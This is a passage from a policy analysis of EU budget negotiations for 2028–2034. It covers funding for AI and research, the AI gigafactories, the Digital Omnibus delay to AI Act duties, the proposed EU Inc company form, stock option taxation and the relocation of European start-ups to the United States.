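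It is less clear how Costa's offer on research compares with Ireland's. The Brussels Times' *Costa proposes EU funding shifts with spending hikes and revenue reforms* (2026) reports a rise of 57% on the current programme, which began with a budget of €95.5 billion. That would be about €150 billion, less than Ireland offered. But if Costa's staff adjusted for inflation before comparing, the sum in current prices would be higher, possibly above Ireland's.

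Whether research funding is being cut also depends on the baseline. Ireland's figure is 10% below the Commission's proposal but about 65% above the current programme's initial budget. Costa would raise competitiveness spending by 120% compared with 2021–2027, the largest increase in the Brussels Times report after defence, at 232%. The signatories can fairly complain that the drafts are getting smaller, but the part of the budget they want to draw on would still grow quickly in every version so far.

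### The laureates' request and Aghion's two signatures

The 72 Nobel laureates who asked for at least €200 billion on 13 November were defending the whole research programme. Their letter, published by Initiative for Science in Europe, mentions AI once, in a list with quantum technologies, biotechnology, clean energy and advanced materials. The €200 billion figure comes from Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, who recommended doubling the programme to that amount. The laureates argue that the EU should pay above all for things that countries cannot do efficiently alone, and that funding only what promises quick returns would mean missing the discoveries that open new fields.

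Philippe Aghion signed both appeals, which are compatible as long as the total rises. If the leaders granted €200 billion, €42 billion could go to AI and other fields would still share €158 billion, the total in the Irish draft. If the leaders stay at €158 billion, every euro reserved for AI comes out of other research, including the basic research that the laureates want to protect.

The European University Association's *Investing In What Makes Europe Strong* (2026) reports that seven university groups want at least €200 billion, in line with Parliament. They also want the research programme to work with the Competitiveness Fund but keep its autonomy. That condition matters for the letter because a joint AI allocation across both funds would tie them more closely together. Universities fear that industrial priorities would then decide which research gets funded.

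### What the November summit decided

Sankowski had called the summit of 26–27 November the real test of European declarations on AI, Rzeczpospolita reported, but it ended without a decision on AI or the size of the budget. The leaders talked for more than 12 hours and went home early on the second day without an agreement, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders fail to agree on seven-year budget* (2026). Denmark, Sweden, Belgium and Austria boycotted some of Costa's small-group meetings because they objected to the format.

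The leaders will try again in Brussels on 17–18 December, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, has said the meeting could run over. Costa wants a deal by the end of the year because several countries vote in 2027. French President Emmanuel Macron said he could not conclude negotiations after 31 December, with a presidential election approaching. Italy's Giorgia Meloni and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, replied that no deadline binds them. Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026) describes serious doubt that the leaders will give up their red lines in time. In June they agreed to produce a preliminary deal by October (Vasques, 2026, *EU leaders aim for October draft deal on €2 trillion budget*), but they missed that deadline.

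A deal among the leaders would still need Parliament's consent. The day before the summit, members of Parliament told Costa they would not approve the budget unless it grew, according to Euronews' *MEPs warn Costa* (2026). Parliament has made such threats in earlier rounds and settled for modest additions. For the 2021–2027 budget, it won about €16 billion more, including €4 billion for research. If something similar happened this time, research would gain a little at the end, well short of the €200 billion Parliament wants.

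### Why some governments want less, or want something else

Germany and Sweden want a smaller budget with more emphasis on defence and security, and Merz asked for deeper cuts than Costa offered. Both countries pay in more than they get back, and their governments have to defend that at home while cutting their own spending or borrowing for rearmament. They think the EU should show the same discipline and take any extra money for AI from older programmes. Costa partly met their demands with a plan that would raise national contributions only from 0.80% to 0.82% of national income on average. Five new sources of EU revenue, together with the existing ones, would bring in about €60 billion a year. One of the five would draw on the digital revenues of large companies, so American technology firms might pay for some of Europe's AI programme.

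Spain and Italy pushed for more farm and regional money, and Vasques says southern and eastern governments in general want the same. The EU distributes regional money mainly by need and research money by competition. The strongest universities, which are mostly in richer countries, win most of the competitions. The 13 mostly eastern countries that joined in 2004 or later have received less than a tenth of EU research grants. A large AI fund that chose projects on excellence alone would probably spend much of its money in Germany, France and the Netherlands. A Bulgarian or Portuguese minister can therefore see moving money from regional programmes to AI as a transfer from poor regions to rich ones.

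The governments that, like the signatories, would rather fund new technology than farm subsidies want a smaller total budget, and many of those that want a larger one would spend the extra money on something else. Macron, who called the proposed reductions a "strategic mistake", is closer to the letter's position than most leaders, but France is also the largest recipient of farm subsidies and has always defended them. Setting aside money for AI within a budget about the size of Costa's seems more realistic than adding to the total, but the 27 leaders would then have to agree on what to cut.

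### The American comparison

The letter's figure for American investment in AI infrastructure in 2026, "hundreds of billions of dollars", is accurate. Early in the year, Amazon forecast capital spending of about $200 billion for 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent company) $175–185 billion, and Meta $115–135 billion. Microsoft was spending at a rate of roughly $145 billion a year. These figures total about $650 billion, most of it for AI data centres. The total is higher if the companies raised their plans during the year, as they did in 2025.

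At $1.20 to the euro, $650 billion is about €540 billion a year, or almost €1.5 billion a day. Ireland's €158 billion for research over seven years comes to €22.6 billion a year.

| European spending | Per year | Equals this many days of the four companies' spending |
|---|---|---|
| AI, on the rough estimate above | €4.7 billion | 3 |
| All digital technology in the Competitiveness Fund | €7.4 billion | 5 |
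| All research, in the Irish draft | €22.6 billion | 15 |
| The entire EU budget for 2026 | €192.8 billion | 130 |

The last row uses the total that governments and Parliament agreed in the Council of the European Union's *Economic and Financial Affairs Council (Budget), 14 November 2025* (2025). Even if the EU spent this entire budget on data centres, leaving nothing for farmers, regions or researchers, it would spend barely a third of what four companies do.

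The table gives a fair idea of size, but the two kinds of spending serve different purposes. Meta buys machines to own and hopes to earn the money back from advertising and AI products; if it fails, its shareholders bear the loss. A university that receives a European grant spends most of it on salaries, publishes the results and pays nothing back. Some of the American money also goes into data centres in Europe, and some of Amazon's goes into warehouses. The US federal research budget is a closer counterpart to the EU's research programme, and civilian agencies have recently requested around $3 billion a year from it for AI. Europe's governments are not obviously far behind on that measure once national programmes are added to the EU's €1 billion.

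No European company spends nearly as much on AI infrastructure as Amazon does, so the signatories' most important condition may be that the allocation should attract private investment.

### How public money is supposed to attract private money

The EU mainly uses guarantees and co-investment. With a guarantee, it promises to cover part of the losses if a borrower fails to repay. The European Investment Bank (EIB), which the 27 member states own, can then lend to riskier projects. Commercial banks join in because the EIB has already checked the project and carries some of the risk. The EU keeps only part of the guaranteed sum in reserve, since most borrowers repay.

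Under InvestEU, the current scheme, the EU set aside about €10.5 billion to back €26.2 billion of guarantees, which the Commission expected to lead to €372 billion of investment. That is about 14 times the guarantees and 35 times the money set aside.

In co-investment, the EU buys shares in a company alongside private investors. Each public euro attracts much less private money this way, because every investor can lose their whole investment. The European Innovation Council's fund, which invests in young technology companies, reports that each public euro attracts roughly three euros of private investment.

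InvestEU's predecessor, which ran from 2015 to 2020, had an investment target of €500 billion, and the EIB reported that it had exceeded it. But the EIB counted the full cost of every project the scheme supported. If a company builds a €100 million data centre with a €10 million guaranteed loan, the whole €100 million counts, even if the company would have built it anyway. The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, concluded in 2019 that the scheme had helped to raise finance but that the reported figures overstated its effect in some cases. Some of the loans had replaced other public lending, and some projects could have found money elsewhere, though sometimes at a higher price. The signatories' argument depends on how much investment happened only because of the guarantee, and nobody knows that figure.

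AI companies are also harder to support with guarantees than the motorways and wind farms that made up much of the earlier lending. A guarantee works best for a project with steady income and a modest risk of failure. A start-up that trains models has neither, so the lower multiple is the safer assumption. If the EU put all €7.4 billion a year of its digital money into company shares, and each euro attracted three more, the total would be just under €30 billion a year. That would be a large sum for European start-ups, but only about a twentieth of what the four American companies spend.

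### The gigafactories

The AI gigafactories are the EU's largest attempt so far to apply this idea to AI. They are part of InvestAI, a February 2025 plan to raise €200 billion of mostly private investment. Of this, €20 billion was for four or five gigafactories with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest for 60 sites in 16 member states. One came from Poland and the Baltic countries, and another proposed a site at Móra la Nova in Catalonia.

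The EU had to change its law on supercomputers before it could fund gigafactories, and the member states' governments adopted the change in January 2026. The EU may pay up to 17% of a gigafactory's construction and equipment costs, and the countries involved must pay at least as much. Private investors cover the rest. For €20 billion of gigafactories, the EU would therefore pay at most €3.4 billion and the member states about the same, leaving more than €13 billion for private investors. The signatories credit the EU with "allocating tens of billions of euros" to the programme, but much of that money would come from member states and companies. Europe's public spending is therefore smaller than the letter suggests, which strengthens the signatories' case.

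The programme has also been slow. The Commission postponed its planned call for formal bids from the end of 2025 to early 2026. Once it picks the winners, they still need power connections, permits and chips, so a site chosen in 2026 is very unlikely to run at full size before 2028. An American company can decide on a data centre and order the chips within weeks, while a gigafactory needs the agreement of a group of investors, at least one government and the Commission.

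Critics' most serious objection to the plan itself is that it may have too few customers. A cluster of 100,000 chips suits companies that train very large models, and Europe has few of those. Mistral, the obvious candidate, has been building its own data centres. The 76 expressions of interest do not prove there is enough demand, because they came from groups that hoped for a subsidy, and few were potential users with a budget. Supporters reply that many smaller users can share a cluster, and that European companies that want to train large models cannot start until they can get the machines at a price they can afford. They may well be right, but a half-empty data centre loses value fast, since its chips are outdated within a few years. Firm orders from users before construction begins would be better evidence of demand than any forecast.

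Another objection is that a programme meant to reduce dependence would spend heavily on American technology. Chips and servers make up more than half the cost of an AI data centre, and most of that money would go to Nvidia, an American company. No European chip could replace Nvidia's at this scale, so the alternative is to have fewer machines. European owners would at least decide who may use their machines, but they would still need American permission to buy the next generation if Washington tightened its export rules.

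The gigafactories would be large for Europe but small by American standards. If each of the 500,000 chips is equivalent to two or three H100s, five gigafactories would hold between 1 and 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That is more than the roughly 860,000 the whole EU has now, but less than Broadcom shipped in one quarter of 2026.

### Does money that misses this budget have to wait until 2035?

Like the gigafactories, two loan schemes are exceptions to the signatories' claim that what the 2028–2034 budget leaves out "will not exist before 2035". The EU introduced defence loans worth up to €150 billion in the fifth year of the current budget. In April 2026, during the sixth year, it adopted a €90 billion loan to Ukraine that Hungary had been blocking (Papunen and Zamponi, 2026, *Outcome of the meetings of EU leaders, 23-24 April 2026*). Each scheme is larger than everything the Commission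 proposed for digital technology over seven years.

But these were loans, which the EU financed by borrowing on the markets, and governments agreed to them because they were frightened by war. Money for grants is harder to find midway through a seven-year budget. The EU's budget for 2026 left only €715.7 million unused under the spending caps, less than 0.5% of the total. The European Chips Act of 2023 had a headline figure of €43 billion, but only about €3.3 billion was to come from the EU budget, and most of that was already intended for research and digital projects.

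The best evidence for the signatories' case is the midterm budget revision of February 2024. The Commission had asked for €10 billion in new money for strategic technologies, including AI. EU leaders approved €50 billion in loans and grants for Ukraine but only €1.5 billion for the technology plan, all of it for defence, and they cut €2.1 billion from the research programme.

The next budget may be easier to change. The Commission's draft of the Competitiveness Fund sets only indicative sums for each area, and officials would decide each year what to support. AI could receive more in 2030 than anyone planned in 2026, without a new law or a unanimous vote. Some governments dislike this flexibility because it gives the Commission more power, and they may still write fixed shares into the final text. If they do, the signatories' warning will be more accurate.

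Some funding for technology companies also comes from outside the seven-year budget. The EIB raises its own money on the markets and plans to provide €70 billion to these companies between 2025 and 2027 through loans, guarantees and share purchases. It can renew the programme whenever its owners agree. The programme cannot replace grants for basic research, because such research earns no money to repay a loan.

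National governments could spend far more than the EU. Their budgets equal almost half of Europe's yearly output, while the EU's equals about 1%. A tenth of a percent of Europe's output would be around €18 billion a year, more than twice the annual digital money in the Competitiveness Fund. Any government could start with its next yearly budget. The drawback is the duplication that Sankowski complains about. Groups of willing countries can pool national money without waiting for all 27, as European Space Agency members do when they choose which optional programmes to pay for.

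The leaders may also fail to agree in time. The EU treaty would then extend the 2027 spending caps from year to year, so the EU would not run out of money on 1 January 2028. But the laws behind most programmes, including Horizon Europe, expire with the current budget, and the Competitiveness Fund would not exist until governments and Parliament had passed the law creating it. A long deadlock would therefore delay AI spending even if every government supported it.

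## Would simpler EU rules help European AI companies?

Changing rules costs the EU budget almost nothing, and most of the changes in the letter's first chapter need only a qualified majority of governments, so they don't depend on the December summit. The signatories ask for further cuts to digital law, a 28th regime for company law and common treatment of stock options. All three would probably help somewhat. The 28th regime and the stock option changes would do more for most AI start-ups than another delay to the AI Act. But the limited evidence suggests that scarce capital and a fragmented market hold European AI back more than digital law does.

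### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets strict duties for "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their task, such as ranking job applicants, marking exams or deciding who gets a loan. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device or a lift. The developer of a high-risk system has to assess its risks, check its training data, keep records, make human oversight possible, and show that the system meets the requirements before selling it.

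These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed tasks and a year later for products. The Digital Omnibus moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, shorter delays than the two-year pause that 49 business leaders requested in 2025, as DIGIT reported. The dates moved mainly because the technical standards were late. Standards turn a phrase like "an appropriate level of accuracy" into something an engineer can test, and without them companies would have had to guess what the phrase required.

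The delay had broad support. Parliament adopted its position in March by 569 votes to 45, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers endorse position on AI Act changes, initiate negotiations* (2026). The final law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. By then, companies that had prepared on time had already spent money that those that waited had saved. This gives companies a reason to put off preparing for the December 2027 deadline.

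The same amendment made the Act stricter in one respect. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned "nudification" apps, which turn photos of real people into fake nude images, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

Most of the best-known signatories' companies gained little from the delay. It helps firms that sell hiring software or medical AI, but a translation service like DeepL mostly falls outside the high-risk category. The transparency rules matter more for ElevenLabs because they require developers to mark synthetic audio so that software can recognise it. Developers of general-purpose models, such as Mistral, have had to document their models and follow a copyright policy since August 2025, and the Omnibus left those duties in place.

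### What could still go

The signatories want the Commission's digital fitness check to end in binding simplification. The Commission opened this review in November 2025, on the day it proposed the Omnibus. Officials are examining how the EU's laws on data protection, online platforms, data sharing, cybersecurity and AI work in combination, and what they cost companies together. In his 2024 report on competitiveness, Mario Draghi counted about 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. A fitness check is only an evaluation, so the Commission would still have to propose new laws, and governments and Parliament would have to pass them.

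Some of the burden is duplication. If hackers steal patient records from a hospital, the hospital may have to report it to one authority under data-protection law and to another under cybersecurity law, on different forms and with different deadlines. A single report would save work without reducing patients' protection. Companies also face different interpretations of the same law. Germany has a federal data-protection authority and separate ones in its 16 states, so a start-up that wants to train a model on hospital data can get different answers in Munich and Hamburg.

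The EU is already simplifying other rules. Ministers were due to hear a presentation on several simplification packages on 19 November, according to the Council of the EU's *General Affairs Council* (2026). Later that month, Parliament approved a package that creates a category of "small mid-caps", companies with fewer than 1,000 employees and up to €200 million in turnover. *Plenary round-up* (2026), from Parliament's research service (EPRS), explains that these companies could then receive some of the relief now limited to smaller companies.

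### The case against further cuts

Digital-rights groups object that much of this "simplification" is deregulation. When the Commission published its plans in November 2025, more than a hundred civil-society organisations and trade unions called on it to stop. The leading critics included the Austrian privacy organisation noyb and European Digital Rights, a network of digital-rights groups.

Hiring software illustrates their argument about the AI Act. Suppose a program ranks applicants and systematically marks down women who have taken a career break. Its developer would originally have had to check for this kind of bias from August 2026, but the new timetable delays that duty by 16 months. The delay also increases the number of systems that never have to comply, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless the developer later changes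 the design significantly. Discrimination and data-protection laws still apply in the meantime, but a rejected applicant rarely knows enough about the software to use them.

The groups were even more worried about the Commission's companion proposal to narrow what counts as personal data and make it easier for developers to train AI on such data without asking for consent. These changes would help developers by giving people less control over their own information.

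This dispute is about particular provisions, so the signatories' promise to keep protecting safety and fundamental rights doesn't settle it. They would have a stronger case if they had started with the duplicate reports and the conflicting regulators, issues on which they could probably have won the support of some of the rights groups.

### One company form for 27 countries

The Commission proposed EU Inc, its version of the 28th regime, on 18 March 2026. The Commission's reason is that companies now face 27 national legal systems and more than 60 legal forms, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *EU Inc. proposal for unlocking the full potential of the Single Market*.

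A hypothetical start-up in Kraków builds software for reading X-rays. It has engineers in Poland, wants a sales team in Germany and a research group in Portugal, and hopes to raise money from a fund in Paris. Today it would probably be a Polish limited company. It could hire in Germany and Portugal through that company, but German hospitals may prefer to deal with a German one. A standard German limited company needs €25,000 in share capital and a visit to a notary. The Paris fund would pay lawyers to check how Polish law treats the start-up's shares, and might ask the founders to move the company to a country whose company law the fund knows better.

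With EU Inc, the founders would register online within 48 hours for less than €100. Their registration would be automatically valid in every member state (EPRS, 2026). They could sell shares to the fund without having to use a notary or other intermediary, and the fund's lawyers would need to learn only one set of rules for all their European investments. Having one set of rules is probably the biggest gain, because an investor who finds European companies easy to understand may back more of them, while the founders save a few thousand euros and some weeks only once.

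A lot would stay the same. The European Commission's *EU Inc* states that national employment, social and tax laws will continue to apply in full. The start-up would still run three payrolls and pay social contributions in three systems. Its German staff would have German protection against dismissal and could elect a works council. If the sales office in Germany were substantial enough, Germany would tax part of the profit.

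A company would also have to get its product approved separately. EuropaBio (2026), which represents Europe's biotechnology industry, complains that an EU Inc working in a critical technology must still file with each sector regulator and funding body, using different identifiers and timelines. It wants some of these agencies to be able to connect to the common system voluntarily.

If the start-up failed, the insolvency procedure would depend on how the negotiations end. The Commission wants a simplified procedure for innovative start-ups so that founders can try again sooner, but governments want to remove it from the proposal. A separate directive aligns parts of national insolvency law more closely, but Agence Europe's *MEPs approve provisional agreement with EU Council* (2025) notes that differences between countries remain.

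### What governments took out

The Council of the EU's *EU Inc* (2026) confirms that the ministers adopted their negotiating position on 23 October. EconoTimes' *EU Council Negotiating Position Omits Proposed Central Register for EU Inc* (2026) describes what they changed.

| | Commission, March 2026 | Governments, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Online registration | 48 hours, under €100 | Two days, at most €100 |
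| Central EU register | Yes, as a second step | No |
| Insolvency rules | Simplified procedure for innovative start-ups | None |
| Common tax timing for stock options | Any EU Inc | Only below 750 employees and up to €150 million turnover |

Founders object most to the lack of a central register. Tech.eu's *100 days to save EU Inc* (2026) carries a September letter in which founders and investors warned that the new company form could become so diluted that nobody would use it. The signatories included Mistral's Arthur Mensch and DeepL's Jarosław Kutyłowski, who also signed The54's letter. They wanted a single official record for every company that banks and investors anywhere could trust, and argued that a common search page on top of 27 national registers would not be enough. In May, EPRS (2026) similarly warned that less centralised information and an uneven business environment could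 limit the benefit of the Commission's own text.

Courts are another weak point. EU Inc would be part of each country's legal system, so a Polish judge and a Portuguese judge could read the same rule differently until the EU's Court of Justice settled the matter. Schaefer (2026) reports in *The EU’s 28th Regime moves closer to becoming law* that some founders therefore wanted an EU-level court for business disputes. The Commission has so far suggested specialised national courts.

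The fear that nobody will use EU Inc has a precedent in the *Societas Europaea*, or European company, a legal form available since 2004. It requires €120,000 in capital and leaves many questions to national law, and it has attracted mostly large firms. EU Inc is much cheaper and simpler, but it becomes more like the older form with each matter that governments hand back to national law.

The Commission asked for a final agreement by the end of 2026, which now looks very unlikely. In October, Euronews' *EU Inc* (2026) was already describing adoption in 2026 as difficult. Parliament has to adopt its position before it can negotiate with governments, and its calendar listed 12 November as an indicative date for the vote. The EPRS round-up of the late-November session does not include EU Inc among the main decisions.

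### Unions, notaries and a former judge

Trade unions fear that companies will register wherever workers have the fewest rights. The Commission and the founders reply that the employment law of the country where people work will apply. Euronews' *What worker guarantees do unions demand to unblock EU Inc?* (2026) reports that unions do not think this closes the loopholes, and they are clearly right on one point.

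In Germany, workers elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with more than 500 employees, and half in those with more than 2,000. Lawyers usually treat these seats as a matter of company law, so a promise about employment law doesn't protect them. Under the governments' text, such rights would generally depend on the law of the country where the company is registered. A firm with 3,000 workers in Germany could register in a country that gives workers no board seats. Governments could choose whether to apply a mechanism meant to prevent this. Esther Lynch, who heads the European Trade Union Confederation, called the approach "a loophole factory for multinationals".

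The X-ray start-up, with perhaps 60 employees, would be far below these thresholds. A size limit would therefore address much of the unions' objection with little burden on young companies. Founders oppose size limits because a company that grows past one would have to change its legal form at the worst time. Parliament could instead require board seats wherever a company employs enough people, whatever its registered address. Science|Business' *MEPs back 28th regime proposal, for all companies* reports that Parliament's January resolution, which most political groups backed, asked for strong safeguards of this kind.

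Notaries, who in several countries check who is founding a company and who really owns it, raise a different problem. Germany's federal chamber of notaries warned of abuse, money laundering and sanctions breaches in dpa-AFX's *Notare warnen vor 'EU Inc.'* (2026). The Dutch notaries' association kept its objections even after the October text, according to Mr. Online's *EU-landen steunen nieuwe EU Inc, notarissen vrezen gebrekkige controles* (2026). Notaries would also lose fees, but the risk is real because a shell company that anyone can set up in two days is useful to criminals. The founders reply that a central register with common identity and ownership checks would let banks and authorities see who is behind a company. Governments removed that register, which disappointed the founders and weakened the best answer to the notaries' concerns.

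Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of Germany's constitutional court, argues that the Commission chose the wrong legal basis for EU Inc and that courts could annul the law, according to the press release *EU Inc. ist in der vorgelegten Form rechtswidrig* (2026). The Commission is using the ordinary procedure, which doesn't require governments to agree unanimously. In 2006, however, the Court of Justice ruled that another European company form, the European cooperative, was correctly adopted under a treaty article that requires unanimity, because it existed beside the national forms and left them unchanged. The Commission's plan to build EU Inc into each national legal order looks designed to avoid that precedent. It is hard to predict whether this will work, and investors may hesitate to use the form until a court has decided.

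### Paying tax on money that never arrives

Ana, another invented example, joins the X-ray start-up on a modest salary and receives 10,000 options, each of which lets her buy a share for €1. Four years later she leaves, and her contract gives her 90 days to use the options or lose them. Investors have just valued the shares at €21 each. She pays €10,000 for shares worth €210,000 on paper, a gain of €200,000.

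If her country taxes the gain at 45% when she exercises the options, she owes €90,000 now. She can't sell shares to pay the bill, because the company isn't listed and nobody is buying. If her country taxes the gain only when she sells the shares, she owes nothing yet. The table shows what she ends up with, assuming the same tax rate in both cases and no relief for later losses.

| Price when she can finally sell | Taxed at exercise | Taxed at sale |
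|---|---|---|
| €21 | €110,000 gain | €110,000 gain |
| €6 | €40,000 loss | €27,500 gain |
| €0, the company has failed | €100,000 loss | €10,000 loss |

In the middle row, Ana sells her shares for €60,000, making a profit of €50,000 before tax. She would owe €22,500 if taxed at sale, but €90,000 if taxed at exercise, when the shares were valued much higher. Some countries would let her deduct the later loss, but often only from other investment gains, which most employees don't have. Ana may sensibly let her options lapse, and a colleague who has seen that happen will ask for a higher salary instead of options.

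Several member states already postpone the tax for some start-ups, under different conditions. Under the Commission's scheme, every EU country would tax the options only when the employee disposes of the shares. Each country would still set its own rate, according to Science|Business' *EU Inc. proposal comes with a new definition of innovative start-ups*, so Ana's colleagues in Germany and Portugal would have the same kind of option plan but keep different portions of the gain.

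The governments' size limits would exclude large unlisted companies, whose employees can have the same problem as Ana. These limits match the ones the Commission first proposed for small mid-caps. The EU has since settled on higher limits for that category, which would be an obvious compromise for negotiators. The tax rule could also be the legally weakest part of EU Inc, because the EU normally needs unanimity to legislate on tax.

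### Does regulation hold European AI back?

Company surveys give the signatories some support. Among firms that had considered AI but did not use it, the most common reason reported in Eurostat's survey was a lack of expertise, and about half of the firms also cited unclear legal consequences. In the European Investment Bank's surveys, roughly two-thirds of EU firms call business regulation an obstacle to investment, and even more cite skills shortages and uncertainty about the future. However, these surveys cover firms of every kind, few of which develop AI, and firms risk nothing by complaining about regulation in a survey.

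Estimates of compliance costs vary widely. In 2021 the Commission estimated that the AI Act would add €6,000–7,000 to the cost of a high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000–7,500 for checking it, or 5–9% of the system's value in total. The same year the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, estimated that a small company with one high-risk system would pay up to €400,000.

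Most of the difference comes from a quality management system, the set of written procedures a developer must follow. A study for the Commission estimated that building one from scratch costs €193,000–330,000 and maintaining it costs about €71,000 a year. The think tank included these costs. Researchers who had worked on the study replied that many firms already have such a system and that most AI is not high-risk. Both points are fair, but a ten-person start-up typically won't have such a system, and a large company can spread the same cost over hundreds of products. Nobody can yet check the estimates against experience, because the high-risk duties haven't started.

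The best evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that has applied since 2018. Janssen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's app store disappeared after the law took effect, and that launches of new apps fell by half. Demirer and colleagues found that European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than similar American firms. So digital regulation can clearly reduce what companies build. These studies don't show how much of what was lost was worth keeping. Some apps may have left because their developers couldn't justify collecting users' contacts, which would be a success for the law, but others may have left only because their developers couldn't afford a lawyer.

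EU rules may not explain why Europe trails in frontier AI. Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, argues that Europe fell behind in technology because of its fragmented market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and difficulty in attracting foreign talent. Google and Amazon dominated their markets long before the GDPR, which supports her argument. American companies also have to follow EU rules when they sell in Europe. Britain and Switzerland are outside the AI Act, and neither has a domestically owned company that competes with OpenAI, though both have privacy laws similar to the EU's.

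In *Europe will lose AI race unless it fixes startup ecosystem*, Badre and Ferguson (2024) likewise attribute the problem to Europe's weak environment for start-ups in general, not to anything specific to AI. McKinsey's *Accelerating Europe's AI adoption* finds that American companies invested about five times as much in AI as European ones between 2020 and 2024. That figure doesn't settle the argument, because the rules may have deterred some investors, but it is hard to believe that adding a few percent to the cost of some products explains a fivefold difference.

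Other kinds of regulation may matter more than digital law. The International Monetary Fund has estimated that barriers between EU countries hamper trade in services as much as a 110% tariff would. Because the method infers barriers from low trade, the estimate also includes the effects of differences in language and taste, but even a fraction of that figure would seriously handicap a software company. EU Inc would remove only a small part of these barriers. The economists Yann Coatanlem and Oliver Coste see the main problem as the cost of dismissing staff when a risky project fails, which they estimate is several times higher in Western Europe than in the United States. If they are right, the signatories' 28th regime would leave the most damaging rules in place, and the unions would fight any version that changed them.

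The rules that most affect computing capacity are those on land, power and permits. The Centre for Future Generations wants special zones with faster permits for data centres, and argues that these would attract private investment without much public money. Parliament moved in this direction in November, when it adopted its position on a law to speed up environmental assessments. It wants to limit a complete assessment to 300 days, with 60 more in exceptional cases. This limit could help a company waiting to build a data centre more than anything in the Digital Omnibus.

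## Why do European start-ups move to the United States, and what would keep them?

Few European start-ups move abroad, but the most successful ones are far more likely to. Founders who have left mainly wanted American customers and funding. The signatories want to keep start-ups in Europe through simpler company rules, investment from pension and insurance savings, government orders, easier terms for university inventions and clearer law on training data. Of these proposals, investing the savings most directly addresses why companies move. Government orders could also help, but trade agreements make it hard to reserve them for European firms.

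### How many leave

*New evidence on startup relocation* (Domnick, Compano and colleagues, 2026) found that 3.3–4.3% of European start-ups with venture capital had moved abroad, compared with 0.3–0.5% of similar start-ups without it. Venture capital is money that specialised funds invest in young companies in return for shares. The study, written for the Commission's research centre, covers almost 17,000 venture-backed companies, according to Science|Business, and nearly three-quarters of those that moved went to the United States. Michiel Scheffer, who heads the European Innovation Council, told the publication that there are "a lot of urban legends" about start-ups leaving.

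The figures are much higher for companies that have already grown. The European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2026) cites Mario Draghi's estimate that about 10% of EU scale-ups move, and a figure of nearly 30% for European companies worth more than $1 billion. Vestbee (2026), a site that covers start-ups in Central and Eastern Europe, reports a Digital Poland Foundation finding that 48% of the region's scale-ups have moved their headquarters abroad.

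| Group | Share that moved abroad |
|---|---|
| European start-ups without venture capital (Domnick and colleagues) | 0.3–0.5% |
| European start-ups with venture capital (Domnick and colleagues) | 3.3–4.3% |
| EU scale-ups (European Investment Bank, citing Draghi) | about 10% |
| European companies worth over $1 billion, 2008–2021 (European Investment Bank) | nearly 30% |
| Scale-ups from Central and Eastern Europe (Vestbee) | 48% |

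Scheffer and the signatories can therefore each cite a figure that supports their view. The signatories are concerned with future global champions, so the lower rows are more relevant to their letter.

CEFS, a research centre at the Technical University of Munich, reports a similar pattern among 11,000 venture-backed start-ups from 17 European countries. The 6% that moved abroad created 17% of the total value, so the average mover is worth about three times as much as the average company that stayed. American investors pick the most promising companies, so this doesn't prove that moving makes them grow. Stefan Weik, one of the study's authors, treats the difference in performance as an upper limit on what the United States adds.

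How often start-ups move also varies by country. Science|Business gives a rate of 14.9% for Romania and 8.8% for Bulgaria, against 1.9% for Italy and Spain. A founder in Bucharest has fewer local funds to approach and a smaller home market, which may be one reason a campaign about this problem started in Poland and not in France.

The signatories write that companies leave "during subsequent financing rounds", but most leave earlier. Of the 11,066 start-ups in Weik's data, 555 moved to the United States, typically within a year of their first funding. Late-stage funding in Europe would come years after that decision. It could still influence founders who move early because they expect to need American investors later. Some founders interviewed by the European Investment Bank's researchers gave this reason.

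The signatories also complain that some Europeans start their companies in the United States. Nobody seems to have a good count of these companies, which don't appear in relocation figures because they never had a European headquarters.

### What a company moves, and why

Moving usually means a "flip". The founders set up a new company in the United States, usually in Delaware, and the shareholders swap their shares in the European company for shares in the new one. The European company becomes a subsidiary, and its engineers stay in Europe. All 71 companies the European Investment Bank interviewed had kept part of their business in Europe, and some had an American parent that was little more than a shell. Domnick and colleagues found that 97% of movers keep operations at home and that only about three-quarters of their chief executives move.

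Europe keeps most of the engineering salaries in such cases, and the taxes on them. A start-up that raises American money after a flip may employ more people in Kraków than if it had remained a European company and run out of cash. But its profits belong to an American parent, its shares will probably trade in New York if it ever lists, and the US government can give the parent orders. A flip is therefore a small loss for employment and a larger one for technological sovereignty.

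The bank's researchers interviewed founders and executives of companies that had moved, 55 to the United States and 13 to Britain. The reasons they gave most often were access to a large single market and access to funding. In 11 cases, they said investors had explicitly asked for the move. Y Combinator, the best-known American programme for new start-ups, invests only in companies registered in the United States, Canada, Singapore or the Cayman Islands. Founders also complained about the AI Act, privacy law and the difficulty of dismissing staff. They were happy with European engineers but had more trouble finding people who could sell complicated products.

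The researchers interviewed only people who had left, so their study doesn't show how many founders faced the same obstacles and stayed. Weik compared companies' results instead of asking founders for their reasons, and concluded that Europe's main disadvantage is less funding and less tolerance for losses. Lack of money is the only cause that both studies support. In Weik's data, product markets hardly held European start-ups back, which contradicts what many founders believe.

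Companies occasionally come back. Euronews' *German AI start-up spends millions to move parent company from the US* (2026) reports that Langdock moved its legal headquarters to Germany and hopes to become a "European hyperscaler". Since a flip can cost millions to undo, a policy that reaches founders before they move their parent company to the US is likely to do more than one that tries to bring them back.

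### The gap in late-stage money

Dealroom and Prosus' *State of AI in Europe* (2026) gives figures for venture capital investment in AI companies in 2025. Dealroom sells data on start-ups, and Prosus invests in them. Dealroom usually counts rounds of $15–100 million as breakout funding and larger rounds as late-stage.

| Stage | Europe | United States | US ÷ Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | $3.6 billion | $4.9 billion | 1.4 |
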